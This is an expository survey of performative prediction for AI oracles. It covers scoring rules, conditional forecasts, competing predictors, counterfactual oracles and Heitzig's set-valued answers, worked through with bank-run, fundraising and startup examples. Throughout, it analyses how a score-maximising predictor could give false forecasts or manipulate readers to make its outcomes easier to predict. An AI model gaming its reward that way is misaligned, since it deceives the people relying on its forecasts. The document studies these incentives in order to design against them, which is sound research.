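The impossibility theorem of Boeken and colleagues covers forecasts that influence which situation arises, and it puts no limit on how abruptly people react to them. In their setting, the forecaster gives a separate probability for each action someone might take. Suppose a campaign organiser can send a mailing, which succeeds half the time, or hold a gala, which succeeds a quarter of the time. The organiser holds the gala only if the forecast is at most 40 percent for the mailing and at least 40 percent for the gala.

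If the forecaster honestly reports a 50 percent chance of success for the mailing and 25 percent for the gala, the organiser chooses the mailing and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 40 percent for both, the organiser holds the gala. That forecast is 15 points too high for the gala, but the expected penalty is only 0.21, because an event with a 25 percent chance is easier to predict than one with a 50 percent chance.

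The theorem applies to any score under which some wrong forecast of an easy situation earns more than the correct forecast of a hard one. The proof constructs a world in which the easy situation arises only after that wrong forecast. The Brier, log and exponential scores all meet this condition, although the exponential score had a guarantee for a single probability, which relied on a limited slope.

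Random decisions alone don't make honesty optimal. If the organiser picks a plan by coin flip a third of the time and otherwise follows the rule, the expected penalty is about 0.24 for the honest forecasts and 0.22 for the false ones.

### Scoring the estimated gap

These theorems all concern scores computed from one outcome at a time. Boeken and colleagues avoid them by scoring an estimate of the gap between the forecast p and the resulting probability f(p). For the Brier score, the gap is (p − f(p))², which is the expected penalty minus the variance of the outcome. Several outcomes that follow the same forecast are enough to estimate it.

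If the event happens in a share m of n such outcomes, the estimated gap is

(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

Suppose ten similar campaigns all receive a forecast of 100 percent, and eight succeed. The squared difference is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, the correction is 0.16/9, or about 0.018, and the estimate is about 0.022. Another ten campaigns might give a different number, but if the true success rate is 80 percent, the estimates average exactly 0.04:

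1. Chance variation in m inflates the squared difference. Its average is 0.04 + 0.16/10 = 0.056.
2. The average of m(1 − m) is 0.16 · 9/10 = 0.144, so the average correction is 0.144/9 = 0.016.
3. Subtracting gives 0.04, the true squared gap.

The same estimate can be computed by multiplying the forecast's errors on each pair of separate outcomes and averaging the products. If the outcomes are independent, their random variation cancels on average. Squaring the error on a single outcome gives the ordinary Brier penalty, which still includes that variation, so the method needs at least two outcomes per forecast, or two per action if the forecaster gives a separate probability for each action.

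Subtracting the variance removes the predictor's incentive to make outcomes more predictable. In the fundraising example, announcing 100 percent scored better only because it reduced the variance. The estimated gap measures only the error, so the expected penalty is 0 for the honest report and 0.04 for the exaggerated one. In the organiser's case, the expected penalty is again 0 for honest forecasts, and it is 0.0225 for announcing 40 percent for both plans.

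A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* asked for a score that gives every honest forecast the same expected score, and suspected that this might take "batch statistics". No strictly proper score for a single outcome can do this, because the expected score of an honest forecast must be strictly convex in the forecast probabilities. The estimated gap meets the commenter's request, since its expected value is zero for every honest forecast.

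The result of Boeken and colleagues requires only that an accurate forecast exists, and it holds for any number of outcomes for which the formula makes sense. With three or more outcomes, a developer can add up the Brier estimates for each one. For quantities such as a price, Boeken and colleagues give a similar formula based on distances. It takes the average distance between values drawn from the forecast and the observed values, then subtracts half the average distance among the drawn values and half the average distance among the observed values.

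Simply averaging the outcomes, without the correction, already helps a good deal. A predictor that minimises the expected value of (m − p)² in the fundraising example would report:

| Outcomes per forecast | Best report without the correction | Best report with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | not defined |
| 2 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 62.2% | 60% |
| 100 | 60.2% | 60% |

Without the correction, 1/n of the variance stays in the score, which gives the predictor a small incentive to reduce the variance. Boeken and colleagues confirm in simulations that the uncorrected estimate is biased in small samples and the corrected one is not.

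### Using the estimate in practice

The main obstacle is getting several outcomes under the same forecast. A platform that shows one forecast to many separate groups of people can do this. A newspaper that predicts a run on a particular bank can't, because its forecast has only one outcome.

Pooling different questions that received the same forecast can reward dishonesty. Suppose a predictor announces 60 percent for two events whose true chances, after the announcement, are 80 and 40 percent. The errors have opposite signs, so the expected estimate is 0.2 · (−0.2) = −0.04, which is better than the zero an honest predictor would expect.

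The outcomes must also be independent once people have heard the forecast. If ten campaigns all succeed or fail together, m is always 0 or 1, the correction is zero, and the estimate equals the ordinary Brier penalty. The predictor then again has an incentive to make the result more predictable. Weaker dependence, such as that caused by a shared economic shock, restores part of that incentive.

Noise is a smaller problem because, as Boeken and colleagues point out, it doesn't affect which forecast has the best expected score. It does slow learning. With ten outcomes, the estimated score of the honest 60 percent report has a standard deviation of about 0.036, nearly as large as the 0.04 gap between it and a report of 100 percent. The gap is smaller still when influence is strong. For a straight-line map with slope s and fixed point p*, the expected penalty for reporting p is (1 − s)²(p − p*)²,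 so at a slope of 0.9, a report ten points from the fixed point has an expected penalty of only 0.0001.

The estimate can also help developers choose between checkpoints after deployment. In the earlier example, the raw Brier score favoured the checkpoint that announced 80 percent over the one that announced 60. Their expected gaps are 0.01 and 0 respectively, so with enough repeated outcomes the developers would choose the second, which is honest. This resembles the fixed payment with audits that Chan proposed, since the predictor is penalised only for inaccuracy. But here the inaccuracy is estimated from outcomes, so no auditor has to know the true probability in advance.

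All fixed points now have the same expected score. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent all have an expected gap of zero. This removes the incentive to give extreme answers, but it creates no incentive to choose the answer under which the bank survives.

The indifference also holds only on average. Estimates vary more for events with probabilities close to 50 percent, so selecting the lowest estimate can favour a particular fixed point by chance. If developers compare a checkpoint that announces 10 percent with one that announces 60 percent, using ten independent outcomes for each, the 60 percent checkpoint gets the lower estimate about two times in three.

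## Asking questions whose answer the prediction cannot move

Estimating the gap requires several outcomes per forecast, and a newspaper that writes about one bank has only one outcome. A developer can instead change the question so that the true answer is the same whatever the predictor announces. For example, the developer can ask what will happen under each action people might take in response, or what would happen if nobody read the answer.

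### Forecasts for each possible action

A forecast usually changes an outcome because somebody acts on it. A conditional forecast gives a separate answer for each action they might take. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, projects global temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified epidemic. Officials read a forecast of the chance of many Covid-19 cases and order social distancing if it is above 50 percent. There are few cases with distancing and many without it. Any forecast above 50 percent therefore makes the true chance zero, and any other forecast makes it 100 percent, so no single number is correct.

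Now suppose the officials ask for the chance of many cases without distancing and the chance with it. The correct answers are 100 percent and zero, and they stay correct whatever the officials decide. The officials compare the two and order distancing.

Boeken and colleagues call an outcome *forecast-invariant*, given the action, if

P(outcome | action, forecast) = P(outcome | action)

Once the action is known, the forecast has no further effect on the outcome. Exactly one conditional forecast is then correct, so the predictor does not have several fixed points to choose from.

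Their theorem describes when this holds, using a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly influences. If every route from the forecast to the outcome passes through the action, the outcome is forecast-invariant. If some route bypasses the action, there is a possible world with the same diagram in which no forecast is correct, because the outcome follows a certain distribution unless the forecast announces it. So the diagram guarantees a correct forecast only if every route passes through the action, although a particular world with a bypass may still have one, as the traffic example does.

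A forecast can often change the outcome in ways that the question doesn't hold fixed. A grim forecast may frighten people into staying at home whatever officials order, so the question must also specify how much they go out. This leaves little to ask about a bank run, because specifying how depositors react already specifies whether there is a run. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

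The theorem also assumes that nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose the officials also see hospital reports. After a mild forecast they order distancing only if the reports are bad, but after a grim forecast they order it regardless. Epidemics under distancing are then worse on average after mild forecasts, so the correct answer still depends on the forecast even when the action is known. Including the hospital reports in the question would remove this dependence.

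Where forecast-invariance does hold and every action remains possible after every forecast, a sufficiently flexible model learns the correct conditional forecasts from one round of training with enough data, and further rounds don't change them. This is true however strongly people react to the forecasts.

Forecasters who can't list the relevant actions can sometimes predict less far ahead instead. Boeken and colleagues cite a Covid-19 study in Germany and Poland that predicted only a short time ahead, too soon for new health measures to have much effect.

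### A lie about the action not taken

A predictor that maximises its score may still give false conditional forecasts, because those forecasts influence which action people take. For example, the organiser from the previous section can send a mailing with a 50 percent chance of success or hold a gala with a 25 percent chance. This time the organiser picks the plan with the higher forecast. The numbers come from an example that Boeken and colleagues adapted from Othman and Sandholm (2010).

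| Forecast for the mailing | Forecast for the gala | Plan chosen | Expected Brier penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25% | Mailing | 0.25 |
| 20% | 25% | Gala | 0.19 |

(Boeken and colleagues maximise the score, so they write the scores as −0.25 and −0.19.) The false report scores better and halves the campaign's chance of success. The predictor's record doesn't reveal the lie, because galas succeed a quarter of the time, as forecast, and nobody sends the mailing. The estimated gap from the previous section averages zero for both reports, so it removes the reward for lying but gives no reason to be honest.

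Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric score, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, solves this problem if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. Any solution therefore has to use an asymmetric score, have the decision maker sometimes take an action that looks worse, or use more than one predictor. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains that symmetric scores are appealing because the decision maker doesn't have to say how much each outcome is worth.

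### Paying for results

*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) gives up symmetry and rewards the predictor with a share of the decision maker's gain. If the organiser's predictor earns one point for a successful campaign and nothing otherwise, its expected score is 0.5 with honest forecasts and 0.25 with the lie. But forecasts of 90 and 10 percent also have an expected score of 0.5 because they lead to the same mailing, so a plain share rewards good advice but not accurate numbers.

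To get an accurate number as well, they sell the predictor shares at rising prices. Each share pays one point if the campaign succeeds, and the predictor buys until the next share costs more than it is worth. The price at which it stops shows the chance of success. If prices rise evenly from 0 to 1, announcing p for the chosen plan means buying p shares for p²/2. If the true chance is q, the expected profit is pq − p²/2, which reaches its maximum of q²/2 when p = q. An honest forecast therefore earns an expected 0.125 points with the mailing and about 0.03 with the gala.

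This payment is half of a score discussed earlier, which adds a one-point bonus to the Brier penalty if the event happens. In the bank run, the bonus pushed the predictor towards a panic. Here it does no such harm, because the organiser wants the event to happen.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, with more than two possible outcomes, a score that always rewards the best recommendation can strictly reward honesty about the recommended action's expected value, but not about other details, such as the chance of one particular outcome. Any reward for those details would make predictable actions more attractive than they should be.

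Boeken and colleagues get around this limit by assuming that the developer also knows a number Δ smaller than the difference in expected value between any two actions. The developer rewards the predictor with its share of the gains plus Δ times a proper score for the forecast, where the share and the score each run from 0 to 1. The predictor can then never gain more from a more predictable outcome than it loses by recommending a worse action.

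Suppose one plan has a 50 percent chance of raising its full target and otherwise raises nothing, while a second plan always raises 49 percent of the target. Their expected values are 0.50 and 0.49. With Δ = 0.2 and a Brier reward, the total expected reward for an honest forecast is 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 under the first plan and 0.49 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.69 under the second. The predictor would therefore steer the organiser away from the first plan, even though it has the higher expected value. The theorem requires Δ to be below 0.01 here, which leaves only a weak incentive for accuracy.

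Both methods need a numerical value for every outcome, and Hudson points out that these values are often hard to specify. Paying for results can also fail if the outcomes change what the decision maker wants or their ability to report those outcomes honestly.

### Choosing at random

In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) use an ordinary proper scoring rule but randomise the decision. The decision maker gives every action a nonzero probability, draws one, and divides the predictor's score by the probability of the action drawn.

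Dividing the penalty by the chosen plan's probability is essential. Without that step, the organiser in the previous section who flipped a coin a third of the time still rewarded false forecasts. Under that rule, the plan the forecasts favour has a 5/6 chance of being chosen and the other has a 1/6 chance, so the division multiplies the penalty by 1.2 or 6. The chances and multipliers cancel, and the predictor's expected penalty is the sum of both plans' penalties whichever plan its forecasts favour. That sum is 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375 for honest forecasts, and it rises to 0.5275 if the predictor announces 20 percent for the mailing.

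Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to those least likely to be graded.

They also prove that every action needs a positive probability of being taken. If two predictors disagree only about an action that nobody will take, any given report earns them both the same expected score, so the score can't make honesty the single best choice for both.

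To get this honesty, the organiser holds the inferior gala one time in six, which lowers the average chance of success from 50 to about 46 percent. Holding it one time in a hundred would keep the average very close to 50 percent. But the organiser would then need about a hundred campaigns for each gala result, and would have to multiply the penalty for that result by 100, which makes learning slow and noisy. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

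Another option, listed in *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), is to score the advice against a proxy or an outcome that can be observed before the decision.

### Making predictors compete

Hudson's method uses a symmetric score and lets the decision maker always take the best action, but it needs at least two predictors. Each predictor forecasts the outcome of every action and receives its proper score for the chosen action minus the average of the others' scores. A predictor that steers the decision maker towards an easily predicted action also raises the other predictors' scores, so it gains nothing.

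Suppose the organiser asks two predictors, takes the more favourable forecast for each plan, and then picks the plan with the higher figure. If both are honest, the organiser sends the mailing and both score zero. Lying now fails in each of these cases:

- One predictor announces 20 percent for the mailing. The other's 50 percent still decides the matter, and the liar ends up 0.09 behind.
- Both announce 20 percent. The organiser holds the gala and both score zero, but either could have gained 0.09 by being honest.
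- One announces 60 percent for the gala. The organiser holds it, and the liar finishes about 0.12 behind an honest rival.

Hudson proves that if all predictors know the true probabilities, the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, and all predictors are honest about that action. Among symmetric scores, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so a developer is unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

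Forecasts for the other actions can still be wrong. Both predictors could announce 10 percent for the gala, and neither would lose anything. If the decision maker wants those forecasts too, some randomisation helps. With competition, the decision maker gives up less by randomising than in the scheme of Chen and colleagues, because they only have to randomise over actions they would be willing to try if they knew the truth. Catastrophic actions can have zero probability.

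The incentive to be honest depends on both predictors having the same information. Suppose a mailing has a 70 percent chance of success and a phone drive has 68 percent, but only one predictor has these figures. Its rival announces 65 and 40 percent. If the informed predictor is honest, the organiser sends the mailing and the predictor beats its rival by 0.0025. If it instead announces 65 percent for the mailing, the organiser chooses the phone drive, where the rival's forecast is much less accurate, and the informed predictor wins by 0.078. It therefore has an incentive to steer people towards the option its rival predicts least accurately. Hudson considers this less of a concern when both predictors are part of the same model.

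The simplest way to train this is with one model and a frozen copy that gives the same answers. The score is always zero, but its gradient usually isn't. For a single forecast under the Brier score, the terms containing the slope of the reaction map cancel, leaving 2(p − f(p)), the same gradient as in training with the outcome held fixed.

Hudson tested competition between predictors in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, using a loss that gave them credit for influencing the decision. Without competition, the predictors became very accurate about the action the decision maker chose. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy rose, and the results kept improving.

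In a second experiment, the predictors had already learned to manipulate. Competition against a slightly different version of the same model, made by randomly switching off parts of the network, reduced manipulation faster and further than removing the credit for influence. Hudson suspects this happened because the decision maker tried a wider range of actions. The experiments support the theory, but the environment was a randomly generated network, and the training could differentiate directly through the decision maker's choice. That requires a formula for the choice, which is not available for real people.

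Competition also doesn't help if the list of actions is too coarse. Hudson imagines a professor who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants but doesn't specify what to order. The predictor can influence the professor to choose a cheap dish by predicting a disappointing lunch. A longer list leaves less room for this. To search it, a decision maker can split the actions in half, ask for a forecast for each half, keep the better one and repeat. For 1,024 meals, this takes ten comparisons.

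### Answers that nobody reads

Conditional forecasts need a list of everything people might do. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, avoid that by asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. They call their design a counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI that does nothing except answer questions. They assume that the system is extremely capable and would manipulate its readers if that increased its reward. One round works as follows:

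1. The operators ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The predictor gives an answer, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer, which happens only rarely.
4. If the draw hides it, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the predictor using a proper score.
5. Otherwise, the predictor gets zero reward and its episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.

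Only hidden answers can earn a reward, so the best answer is the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer. This expectation doesn't depend on the answer, so the reaction map is flat and the ordinary proof of honesty applies. In the bank-run example, the chance of a run without any announcement is a single number, so the predictor can't choose between calm and panic. It also gains nothing by persuading its readers, as long as it can't manipulate the automated scoring.

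Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read the prediction, a company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, while a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on predictions that nobody read, but not on published ones.

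Hiding answers during training would also fix the problem with conditional forecasts. If the organiser can't see the forecasts that are scored, those forecasts can't affect the choice between the mailing and the gala. A proper score then rewards honest forecasts for every plan the organiser might choose, as long as the choice doesn't depend on facts that also affect the outcome.

The method yields training data slowly. If the draw hides one answer in a hundred, the developers get one training example for every hundred questions. Training on historical data would be easier, but Hudson and Treutlein note that the predictor might learn something different from it, since live questions come from a world in which people usually read the predictor's answers.

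The operators also have to be able to score the hidden answers. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the draw hides the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) hides answers only inside the system's planning model, so the operators still see every real answer. The quality of the answers then depends on how well that model represents a world where the answers are hidden.

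### When people do read the answer

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. The answer assumes that nobody reads it, and anyone who has read it knows that this is false. In the traffic example, a counterfactual predictor would report a 60 percent chance of a jam, but once drivers had read that, the true chance would be 30 percent.

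Whether this is a defect depends on what the reader has to decide. An official deciding whether to warn drivers needs to know what would happen without a warning, so 60 percent is the right figure. A driver who has heard the forecast and is deciding whether to set out needs the self-consistent 40 percent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* argues that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating answers.

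Operators can also choose questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it, even if the details change, as Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend. Suppose a closure makes one route an hour slower than another, and a forecast can shift the difference by at most ten minutes. The forecast can change the exact delay but not which route is slower. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, such as which stock will rise most.

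Heitzig would still ask the predictor what will happen after people have read its answer, but would have it report a set of probabilities instead of choosing one.

### Several predictors at once

Hudson and Treutlein raise a different objection, which applies even if each predictor works as intended. They imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what prices would be if nobody read its own answer, taking into account that people will read the other's.

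The same can happen when two newspapers make predictions about one bank. If one newspaper announces p, the other predicts the outcome of that announcement, f(p). The first then revises its answer to f(f(p)), and so on. This process is equivalent to repeated retraining, so the forecasts settle at 10 or 90 percent. The counterfactual question was meant to keep the predictor from choosing between these two outcomes.

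Hudson and Treutlein conclude that only fixed points are equilibria. This is true of the bank run, where f rises with p, but not of every reaction map. With f(p) = 1 − p, one predictor could announce 30 percent and the other 70. Each answer would be correct if people read only the other one, but neither is a fixed point.

A single predictor can have a similar problem, because people who don't get an answer may ask again in different words, and the outcome then reflects one of the predictor's other answers. Asking about a world where the predictor doesn't exist doesn't solve this, because people in that world might build another one. Hudson and Treutlein think the counterfactual would have to be a world where nobody can build any oracle. They know of no way to train a predictor for that, and answers about such a world might not be very informative about the real one.

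A partial solution is to hide related answers together. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators never to ask a second oracle after hiding the first one's answer, because the operators want to know what would happen without either answer. A company could follow this rule by using the same random draw to decide whether to hide each of its predictions, but it couldn't make a competitor do so.

Hudson and Treutlein also suggest replacing the missing answer with one from a much simpler stand-in predictor, which could always give the same probability. The main predictor is then asked what would happen if people read the stand-in's answer. A developer could train for this by publishing the stand-in's answer whenever the draw hides the real one. If both newspapers' predictors are asked what would happen when readers see only a stand-in's forecast of 50 percent, both report 47.6 percent and no feedback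 loop starts.

Publishing 47.6 percent then makes the true chance of a run about 44.6 percent, so the report is off by three points. The choice of stand-in also affects the report. One that always gives 80 percent would lead both predictors to report 82.1 percent. Hudson and Treutlein therefore warn against letting the predictor influence that choice.

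## Choosing between several self-consistent answers

When a newspaper asks a predictor what will happen once people have read the forecast, any of the bank run's three fixed points (10, 60 and 90 percent) is an honest answer. Unless somebody decides how to choose among them, the details of the predictor's training will determine which one it gives.

### Leaving the choice to training

Retraining moves any starting prediction below 60 percent to 10 percent and any above it to 90 percent. If developers draw the starting prediction uniformly from 0 to 100 percent, they will therefore announce a probable run four times in ten. Oesterheld and colleagues nevertheless see an advantage in this arbitrariness, because nothing optimises the choice for a goal. Choosing the fixed point with the best predictor score lacks that advantage, since proper scoring rules favour extreme fixed points regardless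 of how they affect depositors.

Treutlein and Hudson think an arbitrary choice could be safe if there is only one fixed point and it is safe, or if a fixed point picked at random would probably be safe, but neither condition holds in the bank run.

The search method also affects which answer the developers find. Suppose they know the reaction map and look for a fixed point by repeatedly halving an interval. If they start with 20 to 80 percent, they find 60 percent, the one answer that retraining moves away from. A developer who knows this can choose the outcome by choosing where and how to search, and the published forecast will be equally accurate whichever outcome they choose.

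Self-consistent answers can also be far from what would have happened without a forecast. *Predicting perverse donors*, a post on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical company worth a million dollars that makes a yearly profit of $100,000. If an AI forecasts zero profit, the owner may assume a disaster is coming and close the company. If it forecasts ten million, the owner may cancel every project except one big gamble, which then succeeds because it gets all the money. In either case, the forecast comes true. According to the post, most forecasts would probably change behaviour much less, but those that suggest a new course of action are an exception.

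### A rule written by people

Ideally, the system would report whichever fixed point is best for people. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein object in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that this brings back the problem of specifying what people want. Avoiding that problem was a reason to build an AI that only answers questions.

Bengio and colleagues leave the specification to people. In their design, the code outside the predictor can handle each question like this:

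1. It asks the predictor how likely the event would be after each possible announcement, and keeps the announcements that would come true. If there are none, it takes one with about the smallest gap between the announced and the resulting probability.
2. It asks how likely a harmful event H would be after each remaining announcement. The designers have defined H in advance.
3. It chooses by an explicit, audited criterion, such as the lowest predicted chance of H.
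4. It compares the chance of H after this announcement with the chance of H if the system gave no answer. If announcing raises the log-odds of H by a set threshold or more, the system gives no answer.

Suppose H is the bank run, the threshold is 0.5, and without a forecast the chance of a run is 30 percent. The code picks the 10 percent forecast, which lowers the log-odds of a run, so the newspaper publishes it. A 60 percent forecast would have raised the log-odds by about 1.25, and a 90 percent forecast by about 3.04. But if the chance of a run without a forecast were only 5 percent, even the 10 percent forecast would raise the log-odds by about 0.75, and the newspaper would publish nothing.

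Of the criteria Bengio and colleagues allow, only predicted harm distinguishes between the three bank-run candidates. The others include the predictor's training loss, its calibration on the training data, its results on fixed tests, and the size of the gap in step 1. The same predictor produced all three candidates, so the first three measures are the same for each, and the gap is zero for each.

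The case for such a rule is that the newspaper will publish some answer anyway, and people can at least read a written rule, test it on past cases and change it.

Heitzig worries that a predictor could learn to exploit any rule for choosing between answers. The code relies on the predictor for both the list of candidates and the harm estimates. If the predicted chance of harm is 2.0 percent under one answer and 2.1 percent under another, an error of 0.2 points can reverse the choice, even though the two answers may have very different consequences. Bengio and colleagues would reply that their training ignores consequences, so nothing in it favors errors in a harmful direction.

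That argument doesn't cover the people who write the rule. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H a very difficult normative question, and say that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. If H is a bank run, the code always favours a forecast of calm. But if the bank is secretly insolvent, that forecast may persuade more people to leave their savings there, and a definition based on depositors' losses could favour the opposite forecast. An audit showing that the code follows its rule doesn't establish that the designers chose the right harm.

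### An answer that doesn't choose

Heitzig would instead report a *credal set*, which is a set of probabilities rather than a single number. Even a list of all the fixed points can become false once people hear it, because they react to the list too.

Heitzig's main example is a founder who asks how likely a startup is to succeed, and whose behaviour depends on the answer. If the predictor announces a single probability p, the true chance becomes

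g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Retraining settles at 0.1 from any start below 0.8, and at 0.9 from any start above it. Without a forecast, the chance of success is 0.4.

A founder who hears a set C responds to the middle of its range, but the uncertainty is unsettling and pulls the chance back towards 0.4:

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) · g(m) + 0.6w · 0.4

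Here w is the distance between the lowest and highest numbers in C, and m is their midpoint. If the predictor announces the list 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, then m is 0.5 and w is 0.8. The true chance becomes 0.41, which is not on the list.

Heitzig's construction avoids this by taking every possible reaction into account:

1. For each set C, let f(C) be the event's true probability once the predictor has announced C. Announcing the empty set means giving no information, so f of the empty set is the baseline, 0.4 for the startup.
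2. A reader may act on only part of a set, for example its lower end. Let F(C) be the collection of true probabilities that result from all such narrower readings. It includes the reaction to C as a whole and the reaction to no information.
3. Call C self-consistent if F(C) = C. Every narrower reading of C then leads to a probability in C, and C contains nothing else.
4. Report the smallest self-consistent set.

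The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that this smallest set exists. It applies to any map that preserves order, meaning that if C lies inside D, then F(C) lies inside F(D). Here that holds because every narrower reading of C is also a narrower reading of D. The proof takes only a few lines:

1. Consider all sets C for which F(C) lies inside C. The full range from 0 to 1 is one of them. Let M be the part that they all share.
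2. M lies inside each such C, so F(M) lies inside F(C) and therefore inside C. Since this is true of every such C, F(M) lies inside M.
3. Applying F to both sides, F(F(M)) lies inside F(M). So F(M) is itself one of the sets in step 1, and M lies inside it.
4. Hence F(M) = M. Any other self-consistent set is also one of the sets in step 1, so it contains M.

The proof doesn't require the reaction map to be continuous, so a set-valued answer exists even when no single forecast is true. In the school example, students with forecasts below 70 percent get extra help, which raises their chance of graduating from 60 to 80 percent. If students without a forecast get no help, the smallest self-consistent set contains just 60 and 80 percent. One of those two figures will be correct however the school interprets the set.

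The set always contains the baseline, so it is never empty. If the forecast has no influence on the event, the set contains only the ordinary forecast.

### The startup's two answers

Applying F repeatedly, starting with the empty set, builds the smallest set. For the startup, the first round gives 40 percent, the baseline. The second adds 31 percent, the reaction to an announcement of 40. The third adds 23 percent, the reaction to 31 alone, and 27 percent, the reaction to both 31 and 40. After the fourth round, the set has eleven numbers.

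On a fine grid, Heitzig finds that the process fills the range from 10 to about 26 percent and leaves a few isolated values between there and 40. The result contains the fixed point at 10 percent but not those at 80 and 90. The baseline lies below the dividing line at 80 percent, so the reactions drift downwards and never reach the optimistic answers. (The process only approaches 10 percent as a limit. Heitzig therefore works with closed sets, which contain their limits, and proves that the process finds the smallest one if f is continuous.)

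An even-handed variant takes the smallest self-consistent set that contains the baseline and all the fixed points. For the startup, this set is the whole range from 10 to 90 percent.

The formula for f also gives the founder's actual chance of success after each kind of announcement:

| Announcement | True chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40% |
| Smallest set | 22% |
| Even-handed set, 10 to 90% | 41% |
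| The single figure 90% | 90% |

Either set would be an honest answer, since each contains the true chance that results from announcing it. But announcing the smallest set nearly halves the founder's chance compared with saying nothing. A predictor that avoids selecting an outcome by declining to choose between fixed points can still affect the outcome through its answer.

### The interval theorem

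A range with isolated extra values is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers answers that must be intervals. The smallest self-consistent interval then has a simple form under two conditions:

- The reaction g to single numbers is continuous and never falls as the announced number rises.
- People don't overshoot. Their reaction to a set never lies outside the range of their reactions to the single numbers in it.

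The interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated retraining would reach from that baseline.

For the startup, this gives an interval of 10 to 40 percent. If people don't overshoot, the reactions to all ranges within an interval lie between the reactions to its two ends. Each round therefore replaces the lower end with the reaction to it, so the lower end starts at 40 percent and moves to 31, 23, 17, 14, and so on down to 10. The upper end stays at 40 because the answer must contain the baseline. Computing the interval takes only this one sequence of numbers.

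The startup doesn't quite meet the second condition. Announcing a range of 98 to 100 percent would lead to a true chance of about 94.1 percent, while announcing any single number in that range would lead to between 94.5 and 95 percent. But announcing any range within 10 to 40 percent still leads to a true chance between 10 and 40 percent, so the answer is the same.

The first condition excludes self-defeating forecasts, for which intervals can be needlessly wide. In the traffic example, f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, the baseline is 60 percent and the only fixed point is 40 percent. If drivers respond to the middle of a range, the smallest self-consistent interval is 30 to 60 percent, and announcing it makes the true chance of a jam 37.5 percent. The interval contains the true chance, but with only one fixed point, the predictor had no need to avoid choosing between answers. Announcing 40 percent would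 have been accurate and much more useful.

For more than two outcomes, Heitzig replaces intervals with convex shapes. Restricting the answer to a finite family of these shapes ensures that the computation ends, but the proven upper bound on the number of rounds is very loose. For three outcomes and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is about two trillion.

### How much a set-valued answer tells the reader

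The even-handed answer for the startup, 10 to 90 percent, gives the founder very little information. A similar problem can arise with the smallest interval. *Predicting perverse donors* describes a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 and, before handing it over, asks the recipient to predict the donation. The donor then rewrites the cheque for one pound less than any amount predicted. The only accurate prediction is zero, whatever the cheque's original amount.

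The post argues that looser predictions wouldn't restore the link to the original cheque. If a prediction only had to be within £1 of the truth, every amount from zero to the donor's limit of £2,000,000 would qualify. Heitzig's answer keeps the link because it always includes the baseline. If the donor doesn't overshoot, the smallest interval runs from zero to £1,000,000. But that interval covers half of all possible donations, so it would be of little use to a charity planning its budget.

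Wide ranges may be more useful in a safety check. Heitzig suggests that a system could estimate a range for the chance of harm and use the upper end to decide whether to act, abstain or defer to someone else. Ambiguity would then make the system more cautious. But it would rarely act if most questions whose answers affect the outcome produced very wide ranges.

The baseline also determines which fixed points the smallest set can contain. The bank's reaction map rises throughout the range from 10 to 90 percent. If readers don't overshoot, a baseline of 59 percent gives the interval 10 to 59 percent, while a baseline of 61 percent gives 61 to 90 percent. These intervals don't overlap, so a small error in estimating the baseline can completely change the forecast.

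Heitzig argues that the other fixed points can be left out because someone who starts from the baseline and keeps asking for an updated forecast would never reach them. But the founder might want to know that a forecast of 90 percent would also be correct if announced.

Designers still have to decide what counts as giving no information, much as somebody has to choose the stand-in predictor that Hudson and Treutlein suggest. Heitzig acknowledges that choosing between the smallest set and the even-handed one is also a real modelling decision. But designers can make these decisions once, before they know the questions, which leaves much less room to steer a particular outcome than making a new choice for every forecast. The drawback is that the rule can't favour the answer under which the bank survives.

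The hardest practical problem is estimating how people would react to answers they never receive. With whole percentages, there are 5,151 possible intervals, counting single numbers, and developers can observe the reaction to only one of them per event. Heitzig proposes training a network to predict the outcome after any hypothetical report, and using a separate search to find the set to announce. Because the network predicts single probabilities, developers can train it with the ordinary log score, provided that no gradient passes back through the search. But its predictions for reports that nobody has published are extrapolations, and Heitzig leaves open how to make them reliable.

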